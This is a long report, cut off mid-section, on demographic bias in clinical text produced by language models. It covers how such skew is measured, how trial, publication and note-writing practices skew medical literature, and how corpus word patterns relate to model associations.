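# Demographic bias in clinical text written by language models

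## What clinical language models write, and what counts as bias

Demographic bias in clinical text written by language models is a systematic skew in how the models write about patients and the people who care for them, along lines such as sex, race, age or income. Language models now draft practice cases for medical students, summaries of hospital records, consultation notes, advice on how urgently someone needs care, and guidance for families. The skew can affect which people appear in the text, how they are described, or what treatment is recommended. Some of it comes from the medical literature the models learn from, and some arises later, in training or when the models write the text.

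The meaning of "bias" is less settled than its frequent use suggests. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that the papers' motivations were often vague and inconsistent. They argued that calling an output biased involves a judgement about values as well as a measurement.

### How a language model produces text

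Take the opening words "A 54-year-old". For every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every token, which may be a word or a fragment of one), a language model calculates the probability that this word comes next. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the next token in the same way, as a draw from the model's distribution. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

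$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose that after "A 54-year-old" a model gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.3. Neither word is a mistake in a single run, but a hundred runs will produce about 70 men. A prompt's output distribution is the share of each possible answer over many runs, and most claims about bias in generated text are about this distribution. Each word also depends on the words before it, so once the model has written "man", the odds shift for his job, symptoms and treatment. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. Low values favour the most likely words, and high values make the odds more even.

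*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the output distribution directly. The team wrote 50 vignettes (short cases, each describing one patient) across 44 specialties, choosing cases in which the patient's sex doesn't help with the first diagnostic steps. They removed every mention of sex and had four models answer "male" or "female", ten times per case. At a medium temperature, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures illustrate the mechanism better than they describe current products.

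Results for some individual specialties were more extreme than those averages. All four models labelled every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female and every urology patient male. For many single prompts, then, the output was hardly random, and the fairly mild overall skew came from averaging cases labelled almost entirely female with cases labelled almost entirely male. The permitted answers also affected the results, so an output distribution depends on the prompt as much as on the model. When Tsintsiper and colleagues let the models abstain, GPT-4o mini did so every time and DeepSeek did so in 58% of runs.

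These probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. This procedure does not distinguish patterns that reflect who falls ill from patterns that reflect whom doctors chose to write about. Either kind can make "he" appear often near "heart attack", and so raise the probability of "he" in that context.

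Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers and on judgments, made by people or other AI systems, about which of several answers is better. This training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers also use this stage to suppress prejudiced output, but Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* that the people giving feedback may add their own biases where nobody has measured the model's existing ones.

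### Where the text goes

Five uses of language models in care matter most for this report. Teachers can have a model invent patients for students to diagnose. Hospitals use models to summarize long records and to turn recordings of consultations into visit notes. Clinicians and patients ask models for advice on triage (how urgently someone needs to be seen) and treatment. Caregivers (relatives or friends who look after someone without pay) ask them for explanations and practical help.

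The best figures for hospitals come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed a survey of 2,203 American hospitals, conducted between April and October 2025, and found that 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes new text. An earlier study had put the share at 32% in 2024. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of physicians reported using AI for at least one task in their practice. The more widely quoted 81% also includes those who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

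| Use | Share of hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | Share of physicians, early 2026 (AMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73%, from recordings | 28%, together with charts and billing codes |
| Summaries of the record | 33%, for nursing handoff | 28% |
| Discharge documents | 34%, summaries for patients | 30%, together with care plans and progress notes |
| Messages to patients | 42% | 19%, draft replies |
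| Decision support | 54%, including tools that only predict | 17%, help with diagnosis |

The two columns differ partly because a hospital counts as a user even if only some of its staff use the tool. Even a doctor who has the tool may leave it off. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. Those with access to note-writing software used it in only about 30–34% of visits, and roughly 15% of these physicians never used it. So the 73% in the table is far above the share of American visit notes that a model drafted.

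Use has probably grown since both surveys. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that more than half of physicians in a November 2026 poll said they use AI daily. Doximity, a company that runs an online network for doctors, conducted the poll itself, and the figure covers AI used for literature searches as well as writing.

It is harder to count how often language models are used to write teaching cases or help caregivers. Neither is among the 16 uses in the hospital survey. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, mentions earlier research that explored language models as a resource for caregivers of seriously ill children, but the existence of that research doesn't show how many families use models this way.

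### Two kinds of harm

Researchers commonly divide the harms of a biased system into two kinds. Representational harm occurs when text portrays one group less accurately or less respectfully than another. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Su Lin Blodgett that also covers harm to groups when a system "fails to recognize their existence altogether". Bender (2024), in lecture slides that draw on earlier work by Solon Barocas and others, describes allocational harm as the unfair allocation of finite resources. In medicine, that means some groups receive less care, or worse care, than others with the same need.

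The study by Liu and colleagues contains an example of each. They tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and first asked them to invent patients with hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B. None of Baichuan's patients belonged to an ethnic minority, although minorities make up between 7.5% and 11.6% of China's real patients with these diseases. A student who learned from those cases would see no minority patients, which is a representational harm even though no single case contains unkind language.

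In the second part of the study, the team gave the models 19 existing cases and varied only the patient's social details. Across the three models, advice to send the patient to another facility was 4.5 percentage points more common when the patient had no health insurance. Qwen accounted for most of the gap. Liu and colleagues interpret such referrals as a possible refusal of treatment, which would make the harm allocational, though it remains only potential until someone acts on the advice.

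A representational harm can lead to an allocational one. When a model writes a visit note that makes a patient sound unreliable, the note is already a representational harm. It may also cause an allocational harm if the next doctor reads it and prescribes less pain relief.

### Two yardsticks

One way to detect a skew is to compare a group's share in generated text with a population benchmark, the group's real share among patients or caregivers. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* uses this method to compare 36,000 invented patients with published American statistics.

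The other way to measure bias is the counterfactual test, in which researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the person's stated or implied identity. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can observe this comparison for a human patient, who cannot return to the clinic as an otherwise identical person of the other sex. Researchers can make the comparison in a model with two prompts, but a difference between the answers may not come from the change in identity, since a model may answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next.

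The population benchmark measures the probability of a group given a disease, P(group | disease). The counterfactual test measures the probability of an answer given a case and a group, P(answer | case, group), and compares it across groups. Doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. For example, if 40% of patients with a heart condition are women, a model that makes the patient a woman in 40 of every 100 cases it writes matches the benchmark. The same model might still recommend an electrocardiogram for a man with chest pain and relaxation exercises for a woman with the same pain.

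Liu and colleagues applied both measures to the same models, and the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Ernie's invented patients were the most skewed by sex. Men made up 79.2% of its hypertension cases, compared with 42.4% of real patients in China. But its diagnoses were the least affected by the patient's social details. Changing them significantly shifted the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 5 of 19 cases for Ernie and in 11 of 19 for both Qwen and Baichuan, so anyone who tested only the invented patients would have picked the wrong model for diagnostic work. Temperature does not obviously explain the difference between the models, since Ernie's setting was between those of the other two.

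One difficulty with the population benchmark is choosing the population. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, had six leading models create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women hold 33.0% of such posts, make up 49.8% of residents, and would be 50% under an equal split. By all three figures, the output looks skewed towards women, but the gap is much larger against the share of posts. A model that produced 50% women would pass against the resident population and an equal split, but fail against the share of posts. Because an invented character has no true sex, no single output is an error. Only the distribution can be judged, and only against a target that someone has defended.

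The same problem is harder to see in medicine. The easiest figure to find is the share of women among people diagnosed with a disease, but if doctors miss the disease more often in women, that figure already contains the bias the test is meant to detect.

### When a difference is correct

Some differences by identity are good medicine, so a difference alone does not prove bias. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test that a man of the same age with the same pain does not. Sickle cell disease is far more common in people with African ancestry than in people with northern European ancestry, and a doctor who ignored that would make worse diagnoses.

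Definitions of bias in the research literature do not always exclude clinically justified differences. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) defines demographic bias as systematic variation in a model's output by characteristics such as gender, race or age. Taken literally, that would include the pregnancy test. The review reports that 22 of 24 studies found bias, and cautions that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published.

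General tests of fairness also tend to reward models for treating all groups identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 of these tests and found that a model could do well on 32 this way. The paper cites medical research in which models that ignored group differences were worse at correcting racial disparities than models that took account of them. Graders using *HealMed* (2026), a newer medical grading scheme, mark an answer down for stereotyping and also for advice that would be inapplicable or unsafe for a relevant group, for instance because of pregnancy, sex or ethnicity.

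A model that is accurate about groups will sometimes give different answers for patients who differ only in sex. Suppose a rare disease is three times as common in women as in men, and a certain set of symptoms is equally typical in both sexes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with those symptoms has the disease are about three times as high for a woman as for a man. A model that has learned the true prevalence and reasons correctly from it will rank the disease higher for her, and will therefore fail a naive counterfactual test that changes only the patient's sex and expects the same answer. The gap should close as evidence about the individual comes in, and once a biopsy has settled the diagnosis, the patient's sex should no longer affect it.

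Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove a related limit for questions such as which sex has the higher rate of some condition. They score both a model's accuracy and the evenness of its answers between groups from 0 to 1. With two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time can reach at most about 0.47 for evenness, and a model that is always right scores 0. The limit applies when both scores come from the same questions. A model can still state a group's statistics correctly without assuming that they hold for a particular person, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

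Researchers who want to treat a difference as evidence of bias therefore tend to choose cases in which the patient's identity should not matter. Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote their cases for that purpose, and Liu and colleagues picked complaints such as cough, headache and sore throat, which have little connection with a patient's social position. This makes a changed answer much easier to interpret. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore not apply to everyday practice, where the right list of possible diagnoses often depends on who the patient is.

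## How medical writing becomes skewed before a model reads it

A language model learns about patients from what people have written about them, and most patients never appear in any text a model can read. A medical paper identifies a patient as a Black woman, for example, only if she joins a study, the study is published, and the paper includes her race and sex. If some groups are more likely than others to make it through these steps, the mix of patients in the text will differ from the mix in the clinic, even if every sentence is true.

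### The arithmetic of selection

A group's selection rate is the chance that one of its members passes all the filters and ends up in the text with a group label attached. If $p_g$ is the group's share of the population and $s_g$ its selection rate, its share of the labelled people in the text is

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{p_g\, s_g}{\sum_h p_h\, s_h}$$

where the sum runs over all groups. Only the ratios between selection rates matter. If every group became half as likely to appear, there would be less text but the mix would stay the same.

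Suppose doctors treat 60 White patients and 12 Black patients, and their notes state the race of 10% of the White patients and 50% of the Black patients. The notes then identify six patients of each race. Black patients are one in six of the 72 patients but half of those whose race is stated. Of the 60 patients whose race is not stated, 54 are White and 6 are Black, so only one in ten is Black. A model trained on such notes could plausibly learn both that Black patients are common and that a patient of unstated race is White.

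Because the filters' effects multiply, they can also cancel out. If members of a group are half as likely as others to join studies but twice as likely to have their race stated, the group ends up with an ordinary share of mentions. The literature would still have too little data on how its members respond to drugs, so a balanced count of mentions is weak evidence that the sources are balanced.

### Who takes part in studies

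Enrolment by race is badly skewed in the late-stage trials behind drug approvals. Zaaijer and Groen (2025), in *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, compared enrolment in these trials with the American census for drugs approved from 2017 to 2023. Only 20 of the 341 trials (6%) had enough participants from all four groups studied (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Of the trials for drugs approved in 2023, 23% had enough Black participants, 30% enough Hispanic participants and 81% enough Asian participants.

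Location accounts for some of this, since companies run many of these trials partly or wholly abroad. In trials that recruited only in the United States, Black people made up 17.7% of participants on average, above their 13.7% share of the population. A group counts as adequately represented unless its share is significantly below the census figure, so a small trial can meet the standard with a gap that would be too wide in a large trial.

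*Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* divides each group's actual enrolment in cancer drug trials by the enrolment that population figures would predict. The ratio was 0.97 for White participants, 0.50 for Hispanic participants and 0.26 for Black participants. Asian and Pacific Islander participants enrolled in greater numbers than expected, with a ratio of 1.50. At this one step, the selection rate of Black Americans was roughly a quarter of that of White Americans.

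The evidence on women is much more mixed. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026) compared women's share of trial participants with their share of people who have the disease, which is a better benchmark than the census. Across 191 groups of trial participants, the two shares matched in 43.5%, while women were underrepresented in 33.5% and overrepresented in 23%. Women were underrepresented in 8 of 11 cardiovascular trials and overrepresented in all nine migraine trials. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* also found too few women in trials for most heart conditions. Women's share of participants was 0.66 times their share of patients for coronary disease and 0.74 times for stroke, but 1.30 times for pulmonary hypertension.

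The sources disagree about women's enrolment in cancer trials. Women's enrolment matched their share of patients in 10 of the 12 trials that Zaaijer and Groen examined for cancers affecting both sexes, but it was 0.83 of the expected level across the 98 trials in the oncology analysis. Zaaijer and Groen excluded drugs for rare diseases, which include many cancer drugs, so both results may be correct for the trials they cover.

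Enrolling women in trials doesn't help much if nobody analyses their results separately. Zaaijer and Groen give the example of zolpidem, a sleeping pill that can impair driving the next morning for longer in women than in men. The American regulator lowered the recommended dose for women only about two decades after approval, once researchers had analysed the data by sex. Dosing advice written in the meantime is likely to give the same figure for both sexes, and models may still be trained on it.

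None of these counts covers caregivers. The closest evidence comes from Alzheimer's disease, where relatives provide much of the care. *Racial and Ethnic Reporting and Representation in US Alzheimer Clinical Trials* found that 35 of 71 published trials gave no data on patients' race or ethnicity. Twenty gave a figure for Black patients and two for Native Americans. Alzheimer's trials commonly require each patient to bring a relative or friend who can report on symptoms, so if a caregiver cannot take time off work, both caregiver and patient may be missing from the literature. This could plausibly skew caregiver research, but the trial counts don't measure the effect.

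### Which studies reach print

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) is the classic demonstration of publication bias. It examined 74 trials registered with the American drug regulator, including those that never appeared in a journal. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 failed or doubtful. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only 3 were published as failed or doubtful.

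Researchers could produce much of that pattern by not submitting papers, but an experiment shows that reviewers contribute too. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a made-up trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Among reviewers of the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% for the version that found no difference. Reviewers also found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods a lower score, although both versions described the same methods.

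Applying these findings to demographic skew is an inference, because neither study is about patients' identity. If a paper reporting that men and women respond differently is easier to publish than one reporting that they don't, published medicine will overstate differences between the sexes. It could also understate them where researchers never look for a difference or journal editors have no interest in one.

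Researchers' choice of topics also skews the medical literature. In *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, O'Malley (2026) searched for papers from 2018 to 2023 and found 551 on gender differences in health professionals' opportunities, but only 41 on differences in patients' treatment. Training data drawn from that literature would contain far more about female doctors' careers than about female patients' treatment.

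### How authors word their results

Authors can also describe a disappointing result in hopeful terms, a practice researchers call spin. In one sample of randomised trials that failed on their main measure, about 60% of the abstracts contained spin. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite that figure in *Caught in the Web of Words* and ask whether spin misleads language models as it misleads doctors.

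They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on the main measure. All the abstracts contained spin, and an earlier research team had rewritten each one to remove it. In one trial, a breast cancer drug did not delay the disease significantly longer than the comparison treatment (P = 0.43). The original abstract called the drug "at least as effective", while the rewritten one called it "not more effective". They gave both versions of each abstract to 22 models and asked, among other things, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10.

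On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The difference was only 0.71 points for human experts who had answered the same question in the earlier study, and all 22 models were more susceptible than the experts. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but even the models that were good at detecting spin rated the spun versions too generously. Prompting the models to look for spin before giving a rating cut the gap to 1.14 points.

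The spin also carried over into summaries for lay readers. Three models acting as judges scored treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when a summary came from a spun abstract, although no human readers checked those judgements. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, in a further test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, where GPT-4o had written the spin-free versions.

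The pairs don't isolate wording perfectly. Spin includes leaving results out, so some rewritten abstracts report different figures as well as different conclusions, and a reader should rate the two versions somewhat differently. The models' reaction looks excessive when compared with that of human experts. All the models are now old. The evidence on demographic bias is indirect, because the spin concerned treatments rather than groups of patients and the models read the abstracts in a prompt. What models learn from thousands of spun abstracts during training remains an open question.

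### Whose race the text mentions

The worked example above closely resembles a real case in intensive care. *Variation in Mentions of Race and Ethnicity in Notes* (Cobert, Espejo and colleagues, 2024) examined 292,457 notes on 5,573 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The last column below applies the selection formula to the paper's figures, counting each patient once.

| Group | Share of patients | Race or ethnicity stated in notes | Share of patients with a stated race or ethnicity |
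|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.9% | 9.1% | 55% |
| Asian | 17.9% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Latinx | 15.4% | 10.9% | 18% |
| Black | 8.8% | 20.8% | 19% |

Black patients' share more than doubles and Asian patients' share falls by half, without anyone writing a false word.

Doctors sometimes have a reason to mention race, and the mix of diseases explains part of the gap in how often they mention it for Black and White patients. *Differential Documentation of Race in the First Line of the History* (Balderston, Gertz and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,200 patients at one hospital in Virginia, 200 for each of six diagnoses. Race appeared in the opening line for 33.1% of Black patients and 16.4% of White patients. The odds were about 2.5 times as high for Black patients before adjustment for other characteristics of the patients and clinicians, and 1.57 times as high afterward. Black clinicians stated race less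 often than White ones, senior doctors did so more often than trainees, and the trauma surgeons who treated car crash victims rarely did so.

Hospital notes single out Black patients, but published research can mention White patients most often. *ARDS Studies in Critical Care Journals* reviewed papers on acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. All but one gave the number or share of White patients, and 35 gave no figure for any other group. Only 53 papers reported Black patients and 21 reported Asian patients. Which group is mentioned most therefore depends on which kind of text goes into the corpus.

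### What clinicians write about patients

Published estimates of how often clinical notes contain stigmatising language range from under 1% to 71%, mainly because researchers count different things. At the low end, Gogia, Li and colleagues (*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, 2026) searched 15 million notes from New York's public hospitals for nine terms such as "combative", "hysterical" and "difficult patient". Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, 2025) trained software to search 13 million notes from a mid-Atlantic health system for phrases that cast doubt on a patient's word, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian".

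Wider definitions give much larger numbers. *Negative Patient Descriptors* covers 18,459 patients at a Chicago hospital. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, studied 18,646 women giving birth and counted phrases as mild as "complained of itching". The highest figure comes from *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, which concerns any admission-note wording that casts doubt on the patient's history.

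| Study | How common | Black patients compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gogia and colleagues | 0.6% of notes, 3.1% of patients | 4.1% of patients against 4.7% |
| Beach and colleagues | 0.82% of notes | Odds 1.29 times as high |
| *Negative Patient Descriptors* | 8.2% of patients | Odds 2.54 times as high |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | 49.3% of patients | Odds 1.22 times as high |
| *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* | 71.0% of notes | Significantly more common |

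Four of the five found more such language about Black patients. The exception was the New York study, where the raw rate was slightly higher for White patients and adjustment did not reverse the order. Homelessness, addiction and multiple chronic illnesses were associated with much larger differences than race was. The gaps elsewhere shrink as researchers account for more of the patient's circumstances. In the birth notes, the odds for Black patients were 1.39 times those for White patients before adjustment, 1.22 times after adjusting for demographic details such as age and insurance, and 1.16 times after also adjusting for details of the birth.

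Beach and colleagues found no overall difference in how much doubt notes expressed about Hispanic and White patients, and less doubt about Asian patients than about White ones. Terms for drug-seeking were less common in notes on Black patients than in notes on everyone else, although every other doubting term in the study was more common.

Doubting a patient's account may do the most damage when the complaint is pain, because a doctor usually has only the patient's word for how bad it is. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) summarises research documenting inadequate pain relief for Black patients, and one study of emergency department records found that opioids went more often to White, middle-aged, married patients. Treatment also differs by sex, though that evidence extends well beyond pain. O'Malley found a significant difference between men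 and women in 33 of 38 studies of patient records, and a 2026 Euronews article is headlined *Women offered less intensive treatment than men for same conditions*. Such records show what the doctor prescribed but seldom why, so a model that learns from them cannot easily tell undertreatment from good practice.

Most hospital notes are private, so they make up a smaller share of public training data than their volume suggests. Maslenkova and colleagues assembled a medical corpus from papers, guidelines, books and reference sites, and list no hospital records among its sources. Notes matter more when a hospital trains its own model on them, or when a model reads a patient's record to summarise it.

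### Discredited medicine in old texts

Papers stay in a corpus after medicine has abandoned their claims. For years, laboratories adjusted estimates of kidney function upwards for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. American kidney specialists recommended a formula without race in 2021, but many older papers and textbooks that use the adjustment still exist.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions about kidney function, lung capacity, skin thickness and similar topics, five times each. All four repeated discredited racial claims in some answers, though not consistently from one run to the next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the claim that Black people have more muscle as the reason for the old race adjustment in kidney function estimates. These chatbots are long obsolete, so the result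 is mainly of historical interest.

Later studies measure how models treat patients of a stated race instead of asking the models about myths, and the old beliefs predict the results poorly. Maslenkova and colleagues found roughly the opposite of what the myth that Black people feel less pain would suggest, which is that a model trained on medical literature would give Black patients less pain relief.

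### How far anyone has traced the skew into models

The experiment by Maslenkova and colleagues also comes closest to testing whether a biased source produces a biased model. They trained nine small models from scratch, using three designs and three bodies of text. One was their medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, and the other two were general web collections cut to the same size. They took exam cases involving pain, added a label such as "Asian patient" or "female patient", and measured how the label changed the probability the models assigned to each drug.

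When the patient was labelled Black, the medical models leaned towards more pain medication, while the web models tended towards less, particularly for non-opioid drugs. For elderly patients, the medical models gave opioids a lower probability, and the web models tended to give pain relief a higher one. The training text therefore seems to affect even the direction of the bias. But model design also mattered, and because there was only one model for each combination of design and text, chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, with under 180 million parameters. The comparison is with an unlabelled patient, so "more" medication here doesn't mean an excessive amount.

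The comparison between the medical corpus and web text cannot isolate the effect of peer review, because the medical corpus includes preprints (papers posted before review) and also differs from web text in subject, style and vocabulary. The claim that bias in peer review reaches model output is therefore an inference from separate findings: reviewers favour positive results, published text differs from the population it describes, and models trained on different text behave differently. A direct test would train one model on accepted manuscripts and an otherwise identical model on comparable rejected ones, then compare what they write about the same patients.

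## How word patterns become associations inside the model

Researchers have counted words in public pretraining corpora and compared the counts with what language models produce. Word frequency predicts some of a model's associations, but on several measures models differ from their corpora, and some skew in the opposite direction. A skew in the text therefore doesn't always reappear at the same size in a model's answers, and correcting the text may not correct the answers.

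### Counting words that appear together

These studies start by counting co-occurrences, or places where a disease term and a demographic term appear within a set distance of each other. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched for 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, books and code that mirrors the known training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. They looked for terms for race and sex within 50 words on either side of each disease mention. About 43% of disease mentions had a term for sex nearby, and only 8% had a term for race.

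| Group | Share of race terms near the 18 diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Terms for Black people were also more common than real patient numbers would suggest for every disease except hepatitis B. Hansen and colleagues suspect that writers treat White as the default and leave it unstated, much as doctors do in hospital notes. "Black" is also a colour, so a keyword search includes uses of the word that have nothing to do with race.

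They then compared the counts with GPT-4's invented patients. For hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis, GPT-4 exaggerated the share of Black patients even more than RedPajama did. But for tuberculosis, Hispanic terms appeared near the disease less often than real patient numbers would suggest, yet GPT-4 made too many of its patients Hispanic. A model that copied RedPajama's frequencies would have made too few of them Hispanic. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so part of the mismatch could come from differences between that data and RedPajama.

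### Scoring the agreement between two rankings

A better test uses models whose whole pretraining corpus is public. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, ran one, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a number that shows how similarly two lists rank the same items. For each pair of groups, it checks whether both lists put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(x_i - x_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(y_i - y_j)$$

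$x_i$ and $y_i$ are the ranks of group $i$ in the two lists, and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A pair of groups adds 1 to the sum if both lists rank them in the same order and subtracts 1 if the orders are opposite. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives a score of 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The asthma figures in *Cross-Care*, for example, draw on the Pile, a large public corpus of English text, and on real asthma rates from American government surveys.

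| Group | Co-occurrences with asthma in The Pile | Real cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 33,713 | 750 |
| Black | 22,805 | 910 |
| Hispanic | 6,412 | 600 |
| Asian | 5,045 | 370 |
| Indigenous | 3,330 | 950 |

Five groups make ten pairs. White ranks above Hispanic in both columns, so that pair counts +1. White ranks above Black in the Pile, but the real rate is higher for Black Americans, so that pair counts −1. Five pairs agree and five disagree, so tau is 0. With so few groups, a single one can decide the result. Without the Indigenous group, five of the remaining six pairs agree and tau rises to 0.67.

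### Models trained only on The Pile

Chen and colleagues counted co-occurrences for 89 diseases in The Pile, then tested Pythia and Mamba, two model families pretrained only on that dataset. They wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America". For each disease, they filled in each demographic group, averaged the model's raw scores over the ten templates, and ranked the groups. A high score means the model assigns the sentence a high probability.

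White was the most frequent racial group in The Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models often ranked a different group first, usually Black, and Chen and colleagues describe the agreement on the top-ranked race as generally poor. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, while Indigenous people held that position in The Pile for 86 diseases. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both. For sex, The Pile mentioned men most often for 59 diseases, and larger models followed it less closely than smaller ones. The models did not match The Pile any better for diseases that it mentions often.

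Only 15 of the diseases had consistent government figures for real prevalence. For those, the tau between the models and the real figures was near zero at every model size, for both race and sex. The models usually correlated more strongly with The Pile than with the real figures, especially for sex. Chen and colleagues also tested widely used models with other training data, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Their correlations with real prevalence ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05.

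For race, that near-zero result is weaker evidence than it seems that the models haven't learned the real demographics of disease. The government figures are rates within each group, P(disease | group), but the quoted template is about who the patients usually are, P(group | disease). Indigenous Americans have the highest asthma rate in the table, but they make up less than 1% of the population, so White patients outnumber them by more than 60 to one. A model that correctly preferred "Asthma patients are usually White in America" would score lower for it. This problem doesn't affect the result for sex, because there are about as many men as women. With two groups there is only one pair per disease, so an average tau near zero means that the models ordered the sexes correctly about half the time, no better than chance.

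The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women ahead of men for all 15 diseases, although men have the higher real rate for nine of them. Because the ranking hardly changes from one disease to another, it reveals little about what the model has learned about each disease. It more likely reflects how probable the model finds the words "Asian" or "Hispanic" in sentences of this kind.

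The language of the prompt also changed the models' rankings. Llama 2 and Mistral models tended to rank Black people first in English and Spanish and White people first in Chinese and French. The Qwen1.5 models favoured Asian people in English and Chinese, and Black people in Spanish and French. The templates concern patients in America, so the right answer is the same in every language. Chen and colleagues say they have no good explanation, though they suspect the mix of languages in the pretraining data matters most.

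Some of the disagreement between corpus and model may be counting error. Hansen's team found more Black than White terms near diseases in RedPajama, while Chen's team found that White terms were the most common for nearly every disease in The Pile. The two teams used different corpora and keyword lists, and "white" also appears in non-racial phrases such as "white blood cells". Chen's team tried software that would separate such uses from racial ones but gave up because it was too slow for a corpus of that size.

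In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) used a method that takes less work to solve a similar problem with ambiguous medical abbreviations, such as "CA", which can mean cancer or California. They sampled up to 500 of the documents that contain both "CA" and "cancer", had GPT-4o judge how many used the abbreviation in its medical sense, and multiplied that fraction by the total number of matching documents. For example, if 300 of 500 sampled documents were relevant and 10,000 matched, they would estimate 6,000 relevant documents. The same correction should work for "black" and "white", which don't always refer to race.

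### Where frequency does predict what a model learns

Jia and colleagues used those corrected counts to study why models interpret some hospital abbreviations better than others. They wrote 100 questions about abbreviations from real discharge notes and found that models did better on terms that appeared more often in their pretraining corpora. Many everyday hospital terms are rare in those corpora. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes but in only about a dozen documents in Dolma, a public corpus of more than two trillion tokens. Frequency is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model can interpret a term. Whether it also predicts social associations is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is recent.

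Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training, mostly from the open OLMo 2 and Pythia families. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model shows a stereotyped preference if it gives the first version the higher probability. To measure the matching pattern in the corpus, they used pointwise mutual information:

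$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

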